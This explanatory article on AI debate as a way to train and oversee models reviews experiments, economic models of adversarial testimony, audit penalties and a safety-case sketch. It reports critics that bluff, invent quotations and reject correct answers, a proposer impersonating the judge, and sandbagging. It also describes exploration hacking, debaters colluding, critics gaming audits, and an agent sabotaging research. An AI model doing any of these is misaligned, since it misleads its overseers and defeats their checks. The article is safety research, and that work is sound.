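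The 45% is a rough figure because there was only one training run with true answers. That run's accuracy could plausibly have been as low as 75.9%, which would raise the share recovered to 66%. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

What happened after the peak probably matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell even as the reward kept rising.

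The judge's performance was tracked with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 6 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.69. If the proposer then learns to persuade the judge, which now accepts 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.20. The proposer's success rate has risen from 69% to 96%, although the number of correct solutions is still 70. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

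Some of the critiques exposed real errors. In one problem, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and gave a value that no permitted numbers could produce. The critic explained this in fewer than 100 words, and the judge ruled against the proposer. Critics also learned to complain about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but these complaints rarely won most of the judge's votes.

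Debate took longer to train. The researchers had to reduce the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems.

### A critic that learned to reject correct answers

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment that had a less reassuring result. It used the harder questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Two copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, played proposer and critic. The judge was either the weaker Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of Qwen3-30B. Some debates ended with the critique, while others continued with a rebuttal and a final speech from the critic.

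With the Llama judge, debate training made proposals more accurate than training without a critic did, though less accurate than training on true answers. With the stronger judge, the methods differed little. That judge could classify almost all the solutions correctly at the start, so a critic could add little.

In the longer debates, however, Llama's verdicts became much worse after about 50 steps of training, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened to the stronger judge, but more slowly and less severely.

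The critic had learned to condemn every solution, even correct ones, in harsh, emotional language, for example by insisting that the solution fell short of a complete proof. In the longer debates, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it only in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The researchers blamed two features of the game. The critic earned its reward only by getting the solution rejected, and it had the last word. Their comparison with the version without a critic is tentative because it came from one set of runs with a single random seed, and because they had spent more effort improving the debate prompts.

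It may seem odd that proposals improved while verdicts got worse. But the training compared several attempts at the same question, so a proposer could still learn as long as correct attempts won more often than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of attempts are correct, and the critic's attacks change the judge's behaviour as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Judge accepts correct attempts | Judge accepts wrong attempts | Verdicts that are right |
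|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 90% | 40% | 84% |
| Late in training | 30% | 5% | 43% |

Late in training, most verdicts are wrong, but a correct attempt is still 25 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one. Training therefore still rewards the proposer for being correct, though less strongly than before. That incentive would disappear if the critic became equally good at getting the judge to reject correct and wrong attempts.

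### Why the two experiments differed

Kenton and colleagues think the main reason is that Qwen3-30B had little left to learn. It could already solve most of the MATH problems, and judging solutions also left little room for improvement. They believe this is why the other researchers limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). Kenton and colleagues' own model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. A critic that can already recognise most errors may improve mainly by becoming more persuasive.

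The limits on the critic also differed.

| | MATH experiment | Google DeepMind experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Room to improve at the start | Little | Considerable |
| Limit on each critique | 768 tokens, or several hundred words | 50 to 150 words |
| Who spoke last | Critic | Critic in the main runs |
| Judge's verdicts | Rejected more correct solutions | Stable for much longer |

The critic in the main Google DeepMind runs was also rewarded for rejections and spoke last, so those two features don't always ruin the judge's accuracy. But Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post about the work that accuracy collapsed during training in the early runs without a word limit, where the critic won almost every debate.

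The two experiments therefore disagree less than they seem to. In both, a critic allowed enough words learned to exploit the judge, and Kenton and colleagues consider this the default result of debate training with current models. With a 150-word limit, their critic already used more bold text and sometimes dominated the debates, though the proposer's accuracy didn't fall. Nobody has varied the word limit, the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the judge separately, so it isn't clear how much each matters.

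### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. This time, they compared training without a critic, with a critique, and with a critique followed by the proposer's rebuttal. The judge's reliability and the proposer's accuracy were both highest with the rebuttal and lowest without a critic. With the rebuttal, accuracy almost matched what the standard judge had achieved with a critique alone.

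This differs from the experiments with untrained debaters, in which extra rounds did not help. Rebuttals may matter more once the critic has learned to bluff during training. Against the weakened judge, critics routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. A rebuttal gave the proposer a chance to correct these claims. Proposers also used it to write in capitals and accuse the critic, but the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had with the critique alone. Early runs with the standard judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

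In another test, the researchers told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake and give a wrong answer. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training it learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. This happened with and without a critic, though the judge stayed more reliable with one. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

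They then told both players to mislead the weakened judge. The proposer again learned to solve the problems, because it did better when it ignored the instruction. Training didn't stop the critic from inventing errors, because those lies still won debates. The judge was less reliable than in ordinary debates.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction is a fairly mild test. A model that had learned to mislead might be harder to correct. In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported that, in experiments with small models, deliberate underperformance took longer to remove when judges were weaker and when debates were longer.

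### Does the critic need to improve?

In self-play, the critic should improve along with the proposer. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tested whether a better critic helps. Training many versions of a debater takes a lot of compute, so the group instead used best-of-N, in which a model produces many outputs and the experimenters keep the highest-scoring one.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In some tests, it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique, which made a tree of about 52,500 texts and cost around $500 per question. A weaker judge read the debate about each solution and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

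With the tree complete, the researchers could simulate a stronger critic by favouring the critiques that lowered the judge's probability most, and a stronger proposer by favouring the solutions that survived best. Here is a small invented example with three critiques of each solution:

| | Judge's probability after each critique | Average critique | Strongest critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 80%, 70%, 60% | 70% | 60% |
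| Wrong solution | 95%, 90%, 40% | 75% | 40% |

If the critic isn't optimised, the wrong solution looks better than the correct one (75% against 70%). The correct solution wins by 60% to 40% when the critic always uses its strongest critique. Optimising the critic helps in this example because one of its critiques exposes the flaw in the wrong solution.

The researchers used 28 questions, covering programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. When there was no critic, choosing the programming solutions that the judge preferred lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reduced this overfitting to the judge on programming and proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Giving the proposer extra thinking tokens didn't explain the gains on programming and puzzles, but on proofs it worked better than debate.

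Optimising the critic made no measurable difference to overall accuracy. An ordinary critique, written by a model told to attack, was about as useful as the most damaging of ten. The team doesn't treat this as conclusive because there were few questions, the estimates became noisier as the critic became stronger, and an ordinary critic may have been good enough for these problems.

The effect also varied by problem. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually because it produced a numerical counterexample. A stronger critic made things worse on one problem because even the strongest critic couldn't find a working counterexample.

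One of the successes wasn't quite what it seemed. The proposed program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. Two critiques tested it on a network with a central point and two neighbours, where the formula gives 6. The weaker critique also calculated 6, concluded that the formula worked in this case, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. The stronger one calculated 4 and called the formula wrong, which reduced the judge's confidence to about zero.

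The right answer is 5. The first step reaches one neighbour. After that, each attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The stronger critique was right that the formula was wrong, but the calculation that persuaded the judge was also wrong, so selection had found a more effective critique that was still incorrect.

Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the critic. In their early experiments, debating against a fixed critic worked no better than having no critic, so they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the proposer. Differences in method may explain the disagreement. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, the proposer could only choose among 50 existing solutions to each question. A proposer in reinforcement learning changes over many steps and may discover what a fixed critic always misses,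 but best-of-N can't show this kind of learning across questions. The critics in the tree also had no private reasoning, so they often raised several false objections before reaching a real one, which made the judge distrust them.

### Better answers, better verdicts, or more honest debaters?

These experiments measured different kinds of success, and training can produce one without the others. Proposals improved in both mathematics experiments, even where the judge became much less reliable. That improvement may be enough for a developer who wants only a model that gives better answers. As in the original proposal, Kenton and colleagues would keep only the first answer after training. They accept that the critic may lie, and compare it to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt.

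A supervisor who uses a debate to check a particular answer also needs accurate verdicts. The critic from the MATH experiment would be almost useless for this, because it condemned correct and incorrect solutions alike. Training a critic to lead a judge to accurate verdicts seems difficult, even with an answer key. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to say whether solutions were correct, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded another for persuading the judge to reach the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to provide a useful training signal, or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

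The researchers also matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in training. Later proposers beat the same critic more often until training was about 40% complete, and later critics beat the same proposer more often until about 25%. Training made both players better at winning, but the judge decided who won, so these results don't show whether the later critics exposed more real flaws or were just more persuasive.

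None of these experiments directly measured whether debaters became more honest in general. The proposer in the Google DeepMind experiment stopped impersonating the judge when it faced a critic, which is encouraging. But while the critic often conceded early in training that a solution was correct, it rarely did by the end, even when instructed to put the truth first.

The same model plays both critic and answerer, so it keeps some of what it learned as a critic even if the critic's speeches are discarded. Kenton and colleagues say their main reason for using debate is to avoid rewarding bad behaviour by mistake, since a model rewarded for cheating on one task may start to misbehave on others. A critic that wins with an invented quotation is also rewarded for bad behaviour. Nobody has yet tested whether a model that learns to bluff as a critic becomes less honest when it answers questions.

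## Which incentives could make debate reliable?

A critic that bluffs to win is doing what its reward encourages, so a developer might hope to stop the bluffing by changing the reward. Long before anyone proposed AI debate, economists studied a similar problem faced by courts and regulators, which rely on people who know more than they do and want a particular decision. Under some conditions, such people will reveal the truth anyway.

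### When rivals reveal the facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between interested parties is sometimes unnecessary and sometimes not enough to bring out all the relevant information, although it is commonly believed to do so.

Debate may be unnecessary when the decision maker is well informed and suspicious of silence. Suppose the seller of a used car knows its quality on a scale from 1 to 10, and can either prove the figure or stay silent. The seller of a 10 will prove it. A careful buyer then infers that a silent seller has at most a 9, so the seller of a 9 has to prove it too, and so on down the scale. A trusting buyer who takes silence to mean an average car will overpay for the bad ones.

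A rival who wants to stop the sale and can prove the car's faults would protect even the trusting buyer. Milgrom and Roberts found that if the parties' interests conflict enough, competition between them can reduce or even remove the decision maker's need to be knowledgeable and suspicious. This is encouraging for debate, because debaters' interests conflict completely.

In models of this kind, however, the parties can withhold evidence but can't falsify it, as Emons and Fluet (2009) point out in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*. The quotations in Khan and colleagues' experiment came close to meeting this condition, because a tool marked the genuine ones. Nothing similar marks a genuine objection to step 14 of a proof. The rival also has to find a flaw before it can reveal it, so rewarding a weaker debater for winning doesn't help if it can't find the flaw in a stronger one's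 case.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

In an adversarial procedure the parties present their own cases, while in an inquisitorial one the arbitrator investigates. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. It is better because the arbitrator can choose which side has to prove its case, and so learn something from a contest that looks inconclusive.

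In an invented example, an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. The proposer can prove a right answer 90% of the time, the weaker critic can disprove a wrong one 30% of the time, and neither can fake a proof. Neither side proves anything for 10% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, so an answer that is neither proved nor disproved is probably wrong. A judge who rejects every unproved answer makes a mistake in 5% of cases, compared with 35% for a judge who accepts every answer the critic can't disprove.

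If both debaters could prove their case 60% of the time, the judge would be wrong in 20% of cases under either rule. So would a lone investigator who discovered the truth 60% of the time and otherwise guessed. The unequal pair has the same average ability but allows the judge to make far fewer errors. In an earlier version of the paper, Shin (1996) attributed the advantage of the adversarial procedure to a similar feature, which is that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last.

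A capability gap between debaters can therefore help if the judge knows which one is stronger and makes that one prove its case. When an older model criticises a newer one, for example, the newer one should bear the burden of proof. But this works only if the stronger debater can't fake a proof. If it can fake a convincing one for half of the wrong answers that the critic fails to disprove, the judge's error rate rises from 5% to 22.5%, slightly higher than with the equal pair.

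Experiments with people give mixed support. Block and colleagues ran mock disputes in 2000 in which the party in the wrong held a damaging fact. When the other party knew nothing about the fact, a referee who led the inquiry (the inquisitorial procedure) found the truth more often than one who only listened (the adversarial procedure). When the other party had a clue about it, the adversarial procedure did better. Block and Parker later looked at the disputes in which the fact never came out and found the inquisitorial referee more accurate, contrary to Shin's prediction. A critic may likewise need some idea of where the flaw is, and an obfuscated argument hides its location.

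Two other models suggest why inequality can harm an adversarial procedure. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) compared a judge who hears each side's most favourable evidence with a neutral investigator who averages a sample, and found that neither is always better. To see what inequality does, suppose pieces of evidence are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the truth is 0. If each side examines three pieces and presents its best one, they present 0.5 and −0.5 on average, which cancel out. If one side examines nine pieces while the other still examines three, its best one averages 0.8, and the sum favours that side by 0.3.

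*Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems* (Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler, 2025) models court cases in which both parties slant their information. The adversarial system produced better settlements when the parties were evenly matched. The inquisitorial system did better once one party had more than a moderate advantage in costs or resources, because the judge had more power to limit that party's bias. In AI debate, word limits on critiques are a crude version of that power.

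### Why pay two advocates?

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why two paid advocates can gather more evidence than one neutral investigator. The investigator is hard to motivate because the decision maker can't see how hard anyone searched and can only pay according to the decision that follows.

Suppose a regulator will approve a product if it sees only favourable evidence, ban it if it sees only unfavourable evidence, and leave things as they are if it sees both or neither. Looking for one kind of evidence costs an investigator 2 and succeeds half the time. The investigator earns 10 if the regulator approves or bans the product. An investigator who finds favourable evidence won't look for unfavourable evidence, because that search would cost another 2 and might cancel out the first discovery.

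Suppose two advocates each earn 10 if the decision favors their side. Each wins when it finds evidence and the other doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time, so searching earns each advocate 2.5 on average. That is more than the cost of searching, so both search. The regulator pays 5 on average, compared with 7.5 for the investigator, and gets a more thorough search.

This reasoning holds only if the advocates have similar ability. If one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, the weaker one succeeds while the stronger one fails only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). That chance of winning is worth 0.4, which is less than the fee for searching, so the weaker advocate does better by not searching. A model in training pays no such fee, but it could have a similar problem, because a critic that almost always loses gets little information about which of its attempts were good.

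### When evidence can be faked

In Emons and Fluet's model, a plaintiff and a defendant both know the true damages and can fabricate evidence, but they pay more the further they depart from the truth, as when an expert witness charges more for a bigger distortion. A judge who knows these costs can infer the true damages from what the parties claim. Suppose the judge expects damages of 10 before hearing anything, and testifying costs 1 even without exaggeration. By their formula, a plaintiff whose true damages are about 12.1 will claim 13, and the judge will award 12.1.

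In this model, exaggeration wastes money but doesn't mislead the judge. Debate would be different, because a language model can write an invented quotation as easily as a real one. A stronger debater may also be able to make a bigger distortion look just as plausible, and the judge won't know how much to discount it. One response is to deter fabrication by punishing it.

### A penalty for spurious critiques

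In the experiment with MATH problems, the critic learned to condemn every solution. The researchers suggested a large penalty for any critique the proposer can show is spurious. They hadn't tried this when they reported their results, but a calculation with invented figures shows what it would require.

Suppose a critic earns 1 point when the judge rejects an answer, whether the critic attacked the answer or agreed with it. The critic loses *P* points for each spurious critique that a detector finds.

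When the answer is right, a critic that attacks it gets the judge to reject it 40% of the time. If the critic agrees with the answer instead, the judge still rejects it 10% of the time. The critic earns 1 point for each rejection and loses *P* points whenever the detector catches a spurious attack. Since the detector catches half of these attacks, attacking a right answer earns 0.4 − 0.5*P* on average, while agreeing earns 0.1. Agreeing is therefore the better choice when the penalty *P* is above 0.6.

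When the answer is wrong, a valid attack succeeds 70% of the time, and agreeing again earns 0.1. But the detector also penalises 20% of valid attacks, so attacking earns 0.7 − 0.2*P* on average. With a penalty above 3, the critic would do better to agree even when it has found a real flaw. Any penalty between 0.6 and 3 deters spurious attacks while keeping valid ones worthwhile.

Now suppose the critic becomes stronger, so that its spurious attacks succeed 80% of the time and the detector catches only 20% of them. Deterring these attacks takes a penalty above 3.5, since 0.8 − 0.2*P* has to fall below 0.1. If nothing has changed for valid attacks, a penalty that high deters them too, so no penalty can stop the spurious attacks while preserving the valid ones. The table shows what happens if the developer had chosen a penalty of 2 before the change.

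| Situation | Attacking earns | Agreeing earns | Critic's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, either critic | 0.3 | 0.1 | Attack |
| Right answer, original critic | −0.6 | 0.1 | Agree |
| Right answer, stronger critic | 0.4 | 0.1 | Attack |

The problem is that the detector now flags 20% of spurious attacks and 20% of valid ones, so its verdicts don't distinguish between them. Greater ability doesn't always have this effect. If the stronger critic also explained real flaws more clearly, so that valid attacks succeeded 90% of the time and the detector penalised only 10% of them, any penalty between 3.5 and 8 would work. A penalty can keep a critic honest only if the detector can still tell its spurious attacks from its valid ones.

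The judge would be poor at detecting spurious critiques, because it would have to recognise the trick that had just fooled it. The proposer may understand the critique better, but it has an incentive to call every critique spurious. Random audits are more promising. The developer mixes in questions with known answers and penalises critics that attack correct answers.

If 5% of debates were audits and the critic couldn't tell which, a penalty *P* above 18 would deter spurious attacks even if they all succeeded. The expected payoff from attacking, 1 − 0.05*P*, would then be below the 0.1 payoff for not attacking. If 2% of the answers in the audits' answer key were wrong, the audits would wrongly penalise only one valid attack in 1,000, and the penalty would have to exceed 600 to deter valid attacks. The critic's persuasiveness hardly matters, because audits compare its verdict with the answer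 key, however convincing the critique is.

Audits rely on questions with known answers, which may look different from the questions debate is meant for. A critic that learned to recognise audit questions could behave well on them and bluff on the rest. An audit also checks the answer but not the objection, so it would miss a critic that rejects a wrong answer for a false reason. Rare but very large penalties also make training less stable.

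### Other ways to change the game

Other proposals repair different steps in the process of exposing a bad argument.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Tests in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let critics agree | Critics attack right answers | Critics may approve wrong answers | Helped some untrained models |
| Let debaters choose sides | Somebody has to defend a falsehood | Both may choose the same answer | Used for proposers in training |
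| Simultaneous closing statements | The last speaker's claims go unanswered | Neither side's final claims get an answer | Apparently none in training |
| Random audits | Spurious critiques win | Audits must resemble other questions | Apparently none |
| Different model families | Both debaters miss the same flaw | One debater may be weaker | Apparently none in training |
| Rewards for calibrated confidence | Debaters sound sure of weak claims | Someone must know the outcome | One small experiment, with no clear gain |

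**Letting critics agree** protects right answers only if the reward makes agreement worthwhile. But if the critic earns 1 point whenever the judge follows its recommendation, it can do better by agreeing even when the answer is wrong. With the first set of figures above, the judge accepts 90% of the answers the critic agrees with, right or wrong, while a valid attack succeeds only 70% of the time. The critic would then approve everything instead of condemning everything. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments also erred mostly by approving wrong answers, although nobody had trained them to win.

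Letting the stronger debater choose its side can make a capability gap help the truth win. In the earlier invented ratings for a weak and a strong debater, the truth won 62% of the time on average when nobody knew which side the stronger one was on. If the stronger one chooses first, it has an 88% chance of winning with the correct answer and a 64% chance with the incorrect one, so it will choose the correct answer if it knows which one that is. But if the judge firmly believes something false, the incentive to win leads it to choose the falsehood.

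When both debaters choose their solutions freely, they may have nothing to argue about. In the MATH experiment, debaters often gave essentially the same solution, then agreed or argued about superficial details. The experiment therefore switched to a single proposer and a critic, which guarantees a disagreement but also gives the critic a reason to invent one.

The same team suggested simultaneous closing statements, so that neither debater could save its attack until the other had finished. But each could still make a false claim that the other couldn't answer, so the judge would have to ignore any objection first raised in a closing statement. Kenton and colleagues' alternative, a final rebuttal from the proposer, helped a weakened judge. But it gives the proposer the last word, which may cause trouble if the proposer is bluffing.

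A debater from a different model family might catch flaws that a copy of its opponent would miss, even if it is weaker than that opponent. Suppose a proposer overlooks 10% of flaws. A critic that overlooks 30%, independently of the proposer, leaves 3% of all flaws undetected, while a critic that is as good as the proposer but has a similarity score of 0.8 leaves 8.2%. Critics with independent errors are hard to find, because accurate models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

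Rewards for calibrated confidence would discourage debaters from claiming more certainty than they have. Under a common scoring rule, a debater states the probability that an answer is right, and its penalty is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. A debater therefore minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its real estimate, as long as somebody eventually learns whether the answer was right.

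If the score depends on the judge's verdict instead, the debater learns to predict the judge. Suppose it is 90% sure that an answer is right but expects the judge to reject it 80% of the time. It then scores best by reporting 20%. Prover-estimator debate also rewards good estimates, but avoids some of this difficulty by asking people to judge only small subclaims. Guan and Hou tried to train small models on it and found no clear improvement.

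Buhl and colleagues also suggest letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get systematically wrong. This would help a truthful debater whose valid objection depends on something the judge refuses to believe. But a debater could also try to block a question because the judge would get it right. Someone would have to decide which blocks to allow, and that person or model may have the same bias as the judge.

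### Winning moves that training never tries

Even a perfect reward can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs. Suppose a debater has a good objection but raises it in only one debate in 1,000. Over 100,000 training debates, the objection comes up about 100 times, and training can make it more common. If the debater raises it in only one debate in 10 million, there is a 99% chance that it never comes up in those 100,000 debates.

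A debater could deliberately keep a move that rare, as in the exploration hacking that Buhl and colleagues describe. Two copies of a model could also collude by ignoring each other's flaws, even though the rules set them against each other. Their rewards always add up to the same total, so a model that cared about the total would lose nothing by ignoring its copy's flaws.

Collusion can remove the advantage of having a second expert. *Collusion and Delegated Expertise* compares a single expert who gathers two pieces of information with two experts who gather one each. The pair is better when nobody colludes, but the single expert is better when the experts can collude with each other and with the person they report to. In debate, the corresponding danger is a model judge that cooperates with the debaters.

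Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models aren't giving up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. This would also cover collusion between debaters because, as one of the researchers explained in an online discussion, a debater that deliberately ignores a flaw could have earned more by pointing it out. A practical advantage of the guarantee is that developers wouldn't have to define scheming or read a model's intentions. They would only need to know whether the model could have scored much higher.

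Nobody yet knows how to obtain such a guarantee, but Buhl and colleagues list several ideas:

- Take many samples from a trusted model and keep the best. If these beat the trained debater, it has probably left good moves untried.
- Freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen one's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back.
- Train a separate model to predict how much a debater would gain from further exploration.
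- Deliberately build models that hold back, then check which training methods make them stop.

They also expect that new techniques for examining a model's internals will be necessary. The sampling test, for instance, can show that a better move exists, but a trusted model may be too weak to find the moves a stronger one is hiding.

Buhl and colleagues point out that more exploration is useful only if the reward is sound. The critic in the MATH experiment explored well enough to learn to win debates with spurious critiques. An exploration guarantee would have shown that the critic had found a good way to win, but not that it was exposing real flaws.

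### What a safety case would need

Buhl and colleagues combine these requirements in a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They imagine a company using a slightly superhuman AI agent for AI research. The main threat is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. The argument rests on four claims.

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
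2. An agent that plays the game that well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Its error rate stays low after deployment.
4. The company can tolerate the errors that remain.

The exploration guarantee supports the first claim. The second claim depends on the debate rules and the judge. Random mistakes by the judge should average out during training, but systematic ones won't. For the third claim, the company would keep running debates about the agent's actions after deployment and retraining it on the results, because otherwise an agent could behave well in training and change its behaviour afterwards.

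To support the fourth claim, the researchers restrict what the agent can do. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing research that would take people one or two weeks, and produces something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre and uses the paper only if it passes every one of several debates. If each debate had a 20% chance of passing a false paper, and their errors were independent, a false paper would pass five debates only 0.03% of the time. If the debates always made the same errors, it would still pass 20% of the time.

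The fourth claim also depends on sabotage requiring many bad actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and effective sabotage requires ten bad actions in one run. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But an agent that behaved perfectly in nine runs and took ten bad actions in the tenth would have the same average rate of bad actions. The company would need evidence beyond this average that the agent can't concentrate its bad actions in one run.

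Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make this argument convincingly with current techniques. They call the missing exploration guarantee a major gap, and expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure. Even a complete version would apply only where a few errors are tolerable, because retraining the agent after a single disastrous answer would be too late.
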